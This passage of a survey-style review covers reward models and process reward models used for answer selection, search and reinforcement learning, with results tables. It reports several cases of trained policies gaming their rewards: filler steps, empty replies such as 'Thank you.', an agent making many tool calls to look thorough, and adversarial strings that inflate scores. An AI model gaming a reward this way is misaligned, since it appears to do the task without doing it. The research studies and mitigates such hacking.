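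| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout hardly changed the peak but softened the decline. Dropout works less well when several criteria cover the same requirement. If three criteria cover it and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, the requirement disappears from the reward only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which gave better gold scores at every model size.

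Yang and colleagues compared dropout with the opposite method, which gives more weight to the criteria on which the policy's answers differ most. That should increase the spread of the rewards, but the late medical score was only 27.0%, lower than with no remedy. They suggest that the policy may be learning to game exactly these criteria. The result fits the earlier warning about spread that comes from a judge's biases, though it is only one comparison.

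Another option is to update the judge as the policy changes. In Dynalize, a method by Baldo and colleagues, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent answers every five steps, looks for bad habits the reward model seems to favour, and writes a penalty for any it finds. A smaller model checks every answer for these habits and subtracts 0.5 points for each. With Dynalize, the counselling score peaked at 3.92 instead of 3.69 and ended at 3.80 instead of 3.37, and the creative writing score ended at 60.5 instead of 54.8. But the method can only react to habits that have already appeared. Replies beginning with "Okay" multiplied as they had without it until a penalty specifically covered them.

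Baldo and colleagues also used the habits they discovered to retrain the reward model, adding about 15,000 pairs to the original 30,000. Its test accuracy barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. When they trained a new policy with the retrained model, benchmark scores again rose and then fell, and most of the habits the policy exploited were new.

Updating the judge repeatedly is also risky. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a judge and a policy that adapt to each other can settle on shared shortcuts unless something outside the loop, such as human labels, corrects them. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs flaws in the rubric before training begins, which a developer can combine with any of these methods.

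### Knowing when to stop

In the runs of Yang and colleagues, stopping at the peak would have beaten dropout. The science run without dropout reached 67.5% near step 200, about 10 points above the best dropout run's later average. The peak is hard to find from the training judge's score, which keeps rising past it, but regular checks with a better judge can reveal it. The gold judge in these runs cost about 20 times as much as the training judge, too much for scoring every answer but affordable for a check every 20 steps.

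Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no second judge. At each checkpoint, the policy writes answers with the rubric in its instructions. The developer then computes how probable the policy finds those same answers with and without the rubric:

gap = average of [log π(answer | prompt) − log π(answer | prompt, rubric)], per token.

The gap is normally negative. It approaches zero as the policy's output without the rubric becomes more like what it would write with the rubric in view. In all four main runs, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the gap levelled off or reversed in mid-training while the training reward kept climbing.

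This signal can show that a policy has stopped learning to meet the rubric's criteria, but not that the criteria are wrong. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept closing until the last checkpoint, even though the panel, judging without the rubric, preferred the untrained policy's answers.

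## Process reward models in search and in reinforcement learning

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, usually a line or short paragraph of reasoning, while the judges discussed so far mostly score whole answers. Liu and colleagues conclude from the literature that process reward models often beat whole-answer judges at selection and search, but that their advantage in online reinforcement learning is less clear. Part of the reason is that selection usually relies on the last or lowest step score, while reinforcement learning adds up the step scores.

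### Learning to score steps

Step labels can come from human annotators, who marked the correctness of each step by hand for PRM800K, a dataset of mathematics solutions. A model can learn to predict their marks. Hand labeling is expensive, so many developers generate the labels automatically. A language model continues the solution several times from the end of a step, and the share of continuations that reach the right answer estimates the probability of success from that point.

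In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) sampled eight continuations per step and labelled the step correct if any succeeded. If each continuation succeeds with probability p, the step is labelled correct with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁸. This is 57% for p = 0.1, 94% for p = 0.3 and 99.6% for p = 0.5. The labels therefore identify steps that have almost no chance of leading to success, but barely distinguish steps with a fair chance from steps with a good one.

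A correct step can also leave the probability of success unchanged. Restating the question, for example, brings the solution no closer to an answer. An incorrect step does little to lower that probability if it is a slip that the model usually corrects.

### One number from many steps

To rank finished solutions, the developer has to combine each solution's step scores into one number. The right rule for combining them depends on what the scores represent. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) uses the last score for a Skywork model that estimates the probability of success, and the lowest score for a Qwen model that looks for the first error.

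*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared six rules for picking one of eight solutions based on the scores of their steps, using 23 sets of mathematics problems. Average accuracy was 72.7% with the last step's score, 72.2% with the minimum, 72.1% with the mean and 72.0% with the product, and chance could explain these differences. The maximum (68.8%) and the sum (67.6%) were clearly worse.

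Reinforcement learning normally uses the sum of the step rewards. An algorithm such as PPO credits each step with its own reward plus the rewards of all later steps. That makes sense in a game, where the player wants the highest total, but in a mathematical solution it makes extra steps valuable. The table compares a solution with five good steps, the same solution with fifty poor filler steps added, and the same solution with fifty filler steps that the judge scores highly.

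| Rule | Five steps at 0.95 | Plus fifty at 0.2 | Plus fifty at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.75 | 14.75 | 54.25 |
| Mean | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.99 |
| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Last score | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.99 |

In the middle column, the judge correctly gives the filler low scores, but the sum still triples because any positive score adds to it. Using the sum in best-of-8 lowers accuracy by only about five points, since the policy writes no more filler than it did before. A policy trained on the sum, however, can learn to write as much filler as the length limit allows.

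### Padding during training

Gao and colleagues showed this in 2024 by training Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics questions with PPO. Every reward included a check of the final answer, weighted 5. Some versions added the score of an outcome model, which predicts whether the whole solution is correct, and others added the step scores, with a weight of 1. The table gives accuracy on the MATH benchmark when the policy always writes its most probable next token.

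| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 24.9% |
| Checked correctness | 30.6% |
| Correctness and outcome model | 30.6% |
| Correctness and step scores | 11.2% after one epoch |
| Correctness and normalized step scores | 29.7% after two epochs, 12.4% after five |
| Correctness and step scores with Clip | 30.3% |
| Correctness and step scores with Delta | 30.7% |
| Correctness and step scores with Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

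The outcome model made no difference, probably because its prediction of correctness adds little when training already uses the correct answer. The raw step scores made the policy worse. In one solution, the policy wrote steps such as "Understand pattern." and "Establish formula.", which scored 0.98 and 0.96, and kept adding steps until its total return was 146. Eventually the steps shrank to single words and emoji.

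Checking the answer can't prevent padding if the step scores can outweigh the reward for getting it right. In the earlier example, a correct five-step solution earns 5 + 4.75 = 9.75, while a wrong solution with fifty filler steps scored 0.2 each earns 14.75. Normalizing the step scores delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs that limit the total. *Clip* replaces each step score rₖ with

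min(rₖ − η, 0),

where η is a threshold. Every reward is then zero or negative, so an added step can never raise the total. With η = 0.9, the five good steps earn 0, and fifty filler steps at 0.2 bring the total down to −35. Filler at 0.99 earns nothing but also costs nothing.

*Delta* subtracts the next step's score from each step's score. In a solution with K steps, the reward for step k is

- rₖ − rₖ₊₁ for k < K − 1,
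- rₖ for k = K − 1,
- 0 for the last step, where the check of the final answer takes over.

Adding up the rewards from step k onwards gives

(rₖ − rₖ₊₁) + (rₖ₊₁ − rₖ₊₂) + … + rₖ₋₁′ = rₖ,

where rₖ₋₁′ stands for the score of step K − 1. All the scores in between cancel. The whole solution therefore earns r₁ plus its reward for correctness, however many steps it has. Since no score exceeds 1, the total can't exceed 6 with the weights above.

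The two repairs clearly prevent the collapse, and with them step scores were slightly better than checked correctness alone. Across six policies with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, MATH accuracy changed by −0.4 to +0.9 points when the policies always chose the most probable token, and these differences could be due to chance. With random sampling, all six policies improved, by 0.4 to 1.8 points.

### The probability of success and the change in it

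Even when the total is limited, a step score could measure either the probability of success after the step or the change the step makes to that probability. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two. If Vₖ is the probability of success after step k, the *progress* of step k is Vₖ − Vₖ₋₁.

To compare partial solutions by how likely they are to succeed, a developer needs V itself, but the reward for an individual step should depend on the change in V. Suppose a solution starts with a 40% chance of success, the first step raises it to 60%, and the policy then restates the question ten times, leaving the chance at 60%. If each step's reward is the value of V after it, the rewards total 6.6, of which 6.0 comes from the restatements. If the reward is the change in V, the total is 0.2, all from the first step. Over a whole solution the changes add up to V_K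 − V₀, so padding can't inflate the total if the estimates are accurate.

Progress can also help in search when the search can keep only a few partial solutions. Suppose the latest step lowers one partial solution's probability of success from 60% to 55%, while another's rises from 20% to 40%. Ranking by probability favours the first, even though its latest step made success less likely. Setlur and colleagues therefore rank by the probability plus a multiple of the progress, so that search also explores solutions that are improving quickly.

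In reinforcement learning, rewarding each step for the change in the policy's own probability of success adds nothing new, because the policy gradient for a right-or-wrong reward already credits a step according to how much it raises that probability. Adding α times the same quantity makes the expected update 1 + α times as large but doesn't change its direction. Setlur and colleagues therefore use the change in a different policy's probability of success, and they call that policy the *prover*.

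The prover must be neither too weak nor too strong. Suppose a step raises the base policy's chance of success from 10% to 30%. With the base policy as prover, the step's reward is 0.20. A prover that makes four attempts and keeps a correct one if it finds any goes from 34% to 76%, so the reward is 0.42. With 64 attempts, the prover goes from 99.9% to almost 100%, and the reward is about 0.001. A very weak prover also gives rewards near zero, because it fails whether or not the policy takes the step. Both cases are examples of the low reward variance problem at the level of single steps.

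The labels in Gao and colleagues' experiment resemble those from a prover with eight attempts, since one success in eight was enough for a positive label. But Delta credits a step with the level of its score, while a progress reward credits it with the change in score. PPO reduces this difference by subtracting an estimate of the expected return at each point, which removes much of the level.

Setlur and colleagues tested progress rewards on Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Compared with using an outcome model, adding progress rewards to online reinforcement learning made it 5 to 6 times as sample-efficient and raised accuracy by more than 6%. Search guided by progress rewards was more than 8% more accurate than reranking finished solutions with an outcome model. Setlur and colleagues report that earlier automatically labelled process rewards gained only 1% to 2%, so what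 a process reward measures seems to matter a great deal.

### Credit from the worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, keep ordinary step scores but change how reinforcement learning combines them. Their method, PURE, credits every step up to and including the worst one with the minimum score, and gives later steps no credit. To avoid rewriting the training code, they multiply each score by a weight that is largest for the lowest score:

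r*ᵢ = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ / T).

With T = 0.1, scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 become 0.0003, 0.0007 and 0.0999. The training code still adds them up, but the total is now about 0.10, the lowest of the original scores.

With the ordinary sum, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks was around 30, below the untrained model's 39.5. Steps that planned a solution scored higher than steps that carried it out, so the policy learned to write plans without solving the problems. With the minimum, training was stable for more than 200 steps. The table gives the average benchmark scores of the best checkpoints. "Both" means training with step scores on every problem and checked answers on a tenth of them.

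| Base model | No training | Checked answers | Step scores, minimum | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Step scores alone did about as well as checked answers, and runs that used step scores reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30% as many training steps. Combining the two worked best for all three models. However, the large lead for Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes mostly from one benchmark, AMC23, which accounts for 4.5 of the 5 points by which the combination beat checked answers alone.

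Reporting the best checkpoint also leaves out what happened later in training. At step 270 of the run that used only step scores, the policy began to exploit the process reward model by replying "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The reward model reads from left to right, so its score for such a sentence doesn't take into account that no solution follows. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied only on step scores, but using checked answers on a tenth of the problems was enough to prevent it.

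Taking the minimum of the step scores reverses the incentive that the sum creates. Adding a step can lower the minimum but never raise it, so the safest solution is a very short one. Tiwari and colleagues found the same failure when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, using the minimum score from Qwen's process reward model as the only reward. Within 100 steps the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mistake, so a judge that scores steps by checking for mistakes does not mark it down.

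A policy can also exploit the definition of a step. When Cheng and colleagues subtracted an average reward for every step instead of every token, solutions with many steps lost more reward than solutions with few. The policy learned to write the whole solution as one step, which defeats the purpose of scoring steps.

### Step rewards without step labels

PRIME, a method from 2025 whose name stands for "process reinforcement through implicit rewards", avoids step labels. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains the motive: collecting such labels at scale is prohibitively expensive. PRIME uses the same form of reward as DPO, a scaled log-ratio between two language models, which splits into one term per token:

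β log [π_φ(answer) / π_ref(answer)] = Σₜ β log [π_φ(token t) / π_ref(token t)],

where each token's probability depends on the text before it. The developer trains π_φ so that the total predicts whether the final answer is correct, then uses the separate terms as rewards for the tokens. A filler token that both models find equally probable earns zero, so padding doesn't automatically raise the total.

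PRIME also keeps updating its reward model with checked results from the current policy, so the policy isn't trained against a fixed judge. As Cheng and colleagues point out, this requires checked answers throughout training. In their comparison, a PRIME model built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.9, close to PURE with step scores alone (49.3) and their own training with checked answers alone (48.3). The training recipes also differ in other ways, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the reward.

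DeepSeek's 2025 report on its reasoning model R1 lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. Cheng and colleagues cite the report in connection with the risk of reward hacking, in which a policy exploits rewards from a neural network. Liu and colleagues add that it is hard to decide what counts as a step and to label each step reliably. Rewards based on checked answers avoid all three problems where such answers are available, and R1-Zero was trained with them.

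### Stress tests in 2026

Tiwari and colleagues also trained a policy on only the last step's score from Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter process reward model, so this failure doesn't depend on adding step scores or taking their minimum. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy on problems from the AIME 2024 contest never exceeded 4%. The run shows that reward can rise greatly without any real progress. It doesn't show a loss of ability, because the small policy could hardly solve these problems to begin with.

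To find out what the policy had learned, they rephrased its solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score on AIME 2025 problems dropped from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy averaged 0.246, so about 43% of the gain in score came from wording.

They also searched directly for token strings that raise the scores of flawed solutions. A 100-token string raised the score from Skywork's small model from 0.24 to 0.95, and it also worked on new problems. The attack failed on Qwen's model, whose scores mostly fell, yet this was the model whose policy collapsed into a single sentence. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that taking the minimum step score protected it, because tokens that raised one step's score lowered the scores of others. But such an attack can miss failures that training finds, because it could only insert text into a flawed solution, whereas the policy could leave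 the solution out.

Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, looked for edits that make a correct solution wrong but raise its score. They prove that adding m steps to a solution with k steps changes the mean score by

m / (k + m) × (average score of the new steps − average score of the old steps),

while the minimum can't rise. Their search on Qwen's model mostly found what the formula predicts. It gave the solution a wrong final answer and added fluent "verification" steps with high scores.

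| Problems | Successful edits, mean | Largest rise, mean | Successful edits, minimum | Largest rise, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 44 | 0.294 | 1 | not given |
| MATH-500 | 41 | 0.232 | 19 | 0.020 |

Using the minimum step score is clearly safer against padding, but edits that rewrite the weakest step can still raise it. Hundreds of edits succeeded on another model, from RLHFlow, but none raised the score by more than 0.005, so counting successful edits alone can make a weakness look worse than it is. Fine-tuning Qwen's model on successful edits reduced the share of GSM8K problems with a successful edit from 15% to between 4% and 7%, but the largest score increase in the same test was still about two-thirds of what it had been before.

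As a complementary check, *EST-PRM* (2026) tests whether scores stay the same after edits that don't affect correctness. Such tests need no training run, but they cover only the edits their designers think of.

### Step rewards for agents

For an agent, a step is usually one turn, in which the agent reads the situation, reasons and takes an action. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, trained a 3-billion-parameter agent to play ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks. The method records thousands of games, averages the results of games in which the agent took the same action in the same situation, and trains a process reward model on those averages. The agent then trains against that model, and the cycle repeats. Over three rounds, the agent's success rate rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, 85.8% and 88.1%.

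Each round eventually stopped helping because the policy had moved beyond the games in the process reward model's training data. In a run with a model trained on 10,000 games, success fell from 82% to 70% after 400 steps while the process reward continued to rise. An ensemble of reward models didn't reveal the problem because all its members' scores kept rising too.

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, compared step and outcome rewards on longer tasks. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers, using GRPO and a judge that scored every turn. The advantage of a turn was

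(advantage from the final result) + λ · (advantage from the turn's own score),

where the second term compares the turn with the same turn in other attempts. One version kept λ at 0.5. Another lowered it to zero between updates 20 and 30 of 50, so that only the final result counted afterwards.

| Training | Selecting shots | Rough cut | Fine cut | All tasks | Runs cut off by a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
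| None | 0.657 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.821 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 | 0.3% |
| Fixed λ | 0.482 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 | 44.1% |
| λ lowered to zero | 0.804 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 | 6.2% |

With a fixed λ, the agent learned to appear thorough. It made 166 tool calls per run, compared with 52 for outcome-only training, and often ran out of time before delivering a result. This happened even though the method didn't add the scores of later turns to a turn's credit, so removing that sum isn't enough to prevent reward hacking. If a judge gives high scores to careful inspection at every turn, the agent can still earn reward by continuing to inspect.

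Lowering λ kept most of the early benefit. The largest gain came on fine cuts, which took more than 60 turns on average after outcome-only training. In the untrained model's attempts at this task, the judge rated 17% of turns as good and 36% as bad. An outcome reward gives every turn in an attempt the same credit, so step scores can add more on this task. On the shorter tasks, outcome-only training did about as well or slightly better, except at putting shots in order, where lowering λ raised the score from 0.500 to 0.552.

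Zhao and colleagues chose when to lower λ after seeing the fixed-λ run go wrong, which gives the schedule some advantage. The result is still a recent case of dense rewards beating an outcome reward, and it fits the pattern in PURE, where step scores sped up early training and checking answers prevented the later collapse.

### Discarding a good partial solution

Search leaves the policy unchanged, but it can fail in ways that reranking can't. The most common kind of search is *beam search*. The policy extends each of w partial solutions in b different ways, the judge scores all w × b results, and the system keeps the best w and repeats. With b = 1, the system discards nothing until the end, so the method reduces to best-of-n.

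In beam search, a low score can permanently eliminate a good partial solution. If only one partial solution can lead to the right answer, and the system keeps it with probability 0.95 at each step, it has about a 60% chance of surviving ten steps. A wider beam helps because more partial solutions have to outrank the good one before the system discards it. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the same danger when the system discards partial solutions to which the policy assigns low probability, and concludes that a larger budget alone can't make up for a badly misleading ranking.

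Scores for early steps are also the least reliable. In the experiment by Cinquin and colleagues, the correlation between step scores and final correctness was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. This may explain why beam search did no better than reranking. Beam search solved at most 71.9% of problems, while reranking eight solutions (best-of-8) solved 72.7% with far fewer generated tokens. At least one of the eight solutions was correct on 79.8% of problems, so the judge sometimes failed to select a correct solution that the policy had generated.

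Greedy best-first search, which always extends the partial solution with the highest score so far, reached 46.0%. Monte Carlo tree search, which completes solutions and uses only their final scores, reached 71.2%. The methods that relied least on early scores tended to do best. These results come from one policy and one process reward model, but the mixed beam-search results mentioned earlier from Zhang, Li and colleagues also suggest that search doesn't reliably help.

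The opposite error is giving a high score to a partial solution that can no longer succeed. As in best-of-n, this becomes more likely as the number of candidates grows. Suppose only one candidate can still succeed, and its true score is higher than the others' by two standard deviations of the judge's error. If the errors are independent and normal, the viable candidate gets the highest score 92% of the time against one rival, 71% against seven and 38% against 63. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, analyse this effect for search. A larger budget usually adds good candidates too, but on hard problems most of the added candidates are bad.

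*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found this pattern in practice. Guided search beat repeated sampling at small budgets, in one case by more than 20%, but improved more slowly as the budget grew and eventually fell behind. The reversal was stronger on harder problems and on problems unlike the judge's training data. A developer who tests search only at a small budget would miss this reversal.

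Joo and Klabjan change the selection rule instead of the judge. At each step, their method keeps a set of high-scoring partial solutions that differ from one another. The judge tends to make the same errors on similar solutions, so a varied set is less likely to consist entirely of overrated ones. The method needs no extra training. It improved guided search by 17% to 35% on average and beat both whole-solution and step-level baselines in 14 of 16 settings.

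These methods also assume that the system can return to an earlier point and try another step, which is easy with a mathematical solution. Choudhury notes that an agent often can't do this, because its actions change its environment in ways it can't predict. The agent can still sample several actions and take the one with the highest score, but it may not be able to undo a mistake.

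## Experiments that put the same judges to two uses

Researchers can test whether judges that are good at selecting answers are also good for training by using the same set of judges for both. Few experiments have done this, and nearly all of them use best-of-n for selection and online reinforcement learning for training.

### Selection and PPO with the same reward models

Malik and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind to validate RewardBench 2. To test selection, they sampled 16 answers per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained with supervision but not on preferences, and had each of 113 reward models pick one. The prompts came from seven test sets covering mathematics, code, factual questions, instruction following and chat. The average result of each model's picks correlated at 0.87 with its RewardBench 2 score (95% confidence interval about 0.82 to 0.91).

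That figure applies to a fairly weak policy. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger policies, but so many of those policies' answers were correct that using a reward model to choose among them could make little difference.

For training, they ran PPO on the same Tulu model with 17 of the reward models and averaged the results over nine tasks. The starting policy scored 54.1. Three of the 17 were deliberately made bad by training them on pairs with flipped labels. The table shows 9 of the 17. "Skywork" and "Tulu" are two sets of preference pairs with different prompts, and the PPO prompts came from the Tulu set. The last two columns average different tasks, so only the order within a column is meaningful.

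| Base of the reward model | Training pairs | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B SFT | Both | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu, flipped | 21.9 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu, flipped | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | Both | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
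| Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

Nine of the 17 reward models came from the Tulu family and were trained on correctly labelled Tulu pairs. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but their PPO results all fell between 59.5 and 60.7 and showed no clear relation to those scores. The best PPO result came from the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score of the nine. Their best-of-16 results varied more, from 48.0 to 53.8. Once a reward model was reasonably accurate, further gains in accuracy improved best-of-16 selection but not PPO training.

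The three reward models built on Llama 8B Instruct were the best of all 17 at best-of-n selection, yet PPO with them raised the policy's score by at most 2.3 points, compared with about 6 for the Tulu group. The two reward models trained only on Skywork pairs also gave weaker PPO results. Malik and colleagues say both groups did well in best-of-n, but the table supports this only for the Llama-based models. The Skywork-only models did worse at selection than all but one of the other 12 reward models with correct labels. It therefore seems that a different base model hurt only PPO training, while unfamiliar prompts hurt selection as well.

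Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for PPO should come from the same lineage as the policy. They repeated the Llama runs with a weaker KL penalty, and the gap remained. But the evidence comes from three reward models and one policy, and they didn't test the reverse case by training a Llama policy with Tulu-based reward models. The two lineages are also close, since both start from Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in later training. Razin and colleagues trained Pythia policies with reward models built on Llama and Gemma, and true reward rose every time, so a different lineage doesn't always prevent learning.

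It isn't clear why lineage would matter so much. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text written by their own base model or its relatives. This preference can't explain the gap by itself, because a bonus or penalty shared by all of the policy's answers has no effect on PPO.

### Equal KL does not mean equal optimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had compared the two uses much earlier. A gold reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from most of those labels. The researchers then optimized a policy against each small model, with best-of-n and with PPO, and tracked the gold score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

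- d · (α − β · d) for best-of-n,
- d · (α − β · log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. Roughly, α describes the early gain and β how strongly overoptimization reduces it. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using pools of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for pools of up to 60,000.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

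Gao and colleagues found that this is because reinforcement learning uses much more KL to achieve the same gain or do the same damage, not because it overoptimizes less. KL divergence counts every change in the policy, including changes unrelated to the score. Suppose a policy begins half its answers with "Sure" and half with "Certainly", and training makes it always write "Sure". The KL divergence is log 2, or 0.69, slightly more than the 0.64 of best-of-4, but the answers are no better. Ten independent changes of this kind would add up to 6.9, more than the 5.9 of best-of-1,000.

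Best-of-n wastes very little KL in this way. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that if true quality is normally distributed, a policy with KL divergence K can gain at most √(2K) standard deviations. With a perfect judge, best-of-64 has a KL divergence of 3.17 and gains 2.34 standard deviations, close to the limit of 2.52.

When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the small model's score instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in the small model's score to match best-of-n, but then reached a higher peak gold score. An imperfect judge can therefore be more useful in training than in selection if the developer stops training near the peak.

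Aouad and colleagues also account for the amount of training data. They find that the gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, so more optimization stops helping once K reaches about log M. If data is the limit, going from 10,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about 17%. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the formula fitted well for both best-of-n and *tilting*, which directly raises the probability of high-scoring answers. Tilting leaves out PPO's step-by-step updates, so this suggests that much of the difference Gao and colleagues found comes from how PPO moves the policy.

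*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's verdicts. These methods train no separate reward model, so the result is not a comparison of one judge in two uses.

### An ensemble that was enough for selection but not for PPO

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) tested whether one remedy works in both uses. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus λ times the variance. If four models score an answer 2 and the fifth scores it −3, the mean is 1 and the lowest score is −3. The variance is 4, so with λ = 0.5 the third method gives −1. The last two methods are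 conservative because disagreement among the models lowers the combined score.

The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold reward model had 7 billion, and the reward models in the main experiments had only 44 million. The researchers flipped a quarter of the labels in some runs to imitate disagreement among human annotators. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers, neither conservative method showed any overoptimization. With flipped labels, the conservative methods reached a final gold score up to about 75% higher than a single reward model did, while optimizing the plain mean still led to overoptimization.

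In PPO, the same conservative scores reduced overoptimization, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated the rest. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

One likely reason is that PPO can move much further from the starting policy. Picking the best of 12,500 answers gives a KL divergence of at most 8.4, while some PPO runs exceeded 150. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but PPO can reach answers that the starting policy would almost never write, and all five reward models may overrate those answers. Taking the lowest score helps only if at least one model scores the answer correctly.

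*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) used ensembles for both reranking and reinforcement learning and found shared errors of this kind. Some forms of reward hacking persisted because every member made similar mistakes. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately generalized better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed, the kind Coste and colleagues used. More varied ensembles might therefore depend less on a KL penalty.

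The role of the KL penalty is uncertain. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like early stopping and didn't improve the gold score reached at a given KL divergence. Coste and colleagues trained for a fixed 3,000 steps, so a penalty that only slowed the policy's change could have appeared to prevent overoptimization.

### Similar accuracy, different overoptimization

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, studied how well accuracy predicts the outcome of each use. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Every model then took a turn as the gold judge for the other nine, giving 90 combinations. The outcome measure was

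(gain in gold score when optimizing the other model) / (gain in gold score when optimizing the gold judge itself).

The rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. The 90 combinations come from only ten models, so they are far from independent, and the difference between the two correlations is less certain than it looks.

The most informative test pairs also differed between the uses. Accuracy best predicted best-of-n results on pairs with a middling chosen answer and a poor rejected one, and PPO results on pairs with a very good chosen answer and a middling rejected one. This fits the earlier analysis of errors among the highest scores. It also means that changing only a benchmark's pairs could make it better at predicting results for one use and worse for the other.

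Testing a reward model on the same subject as the downstream task helped predict best-of-n results more than PPO results. Accuracy on mathematics had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n results on mathematics but only 0.15 with PPO results. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompt influence one another during PPO, which can't happen in best-of-n. Calibration error barely predicted best-of-n or PPO results, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06.

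Accuracy also did not predict which reward models would lead to overoptimization, even in best-of-n. Gold scores hardly fell as the pool grew when the gold judge was the model trained on unflipped labels, but they fell for nearly all the other models when the gold judge was a model trained with 15% of its labels flipped. Some of the models whose gold scores fell had similar accuracy to those in the first case. If scoring errors were independent and normally distributed, accuracy alone would determine how much of the apparent gain was real. It did not, so the kind of error matters as well as how often a reward model ranks two responses in the wrong order.

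### Personalized RewardBench: the same order, different damage

In the most recent of these comparisons, the judges ranked almost identically whether they were used for selection or for training. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognize which of two answers of good general quality meets a particular user's known preferences. The researchers used six reward models for both best-of-16 selection and PPO training, with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy. A larger Qwen model then graded the answers against each user's preferences on a scale from 0 to 1. The starting policy scored 0.136.

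| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |
| Skywork-V2 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-V2 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| Skywork-V2 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
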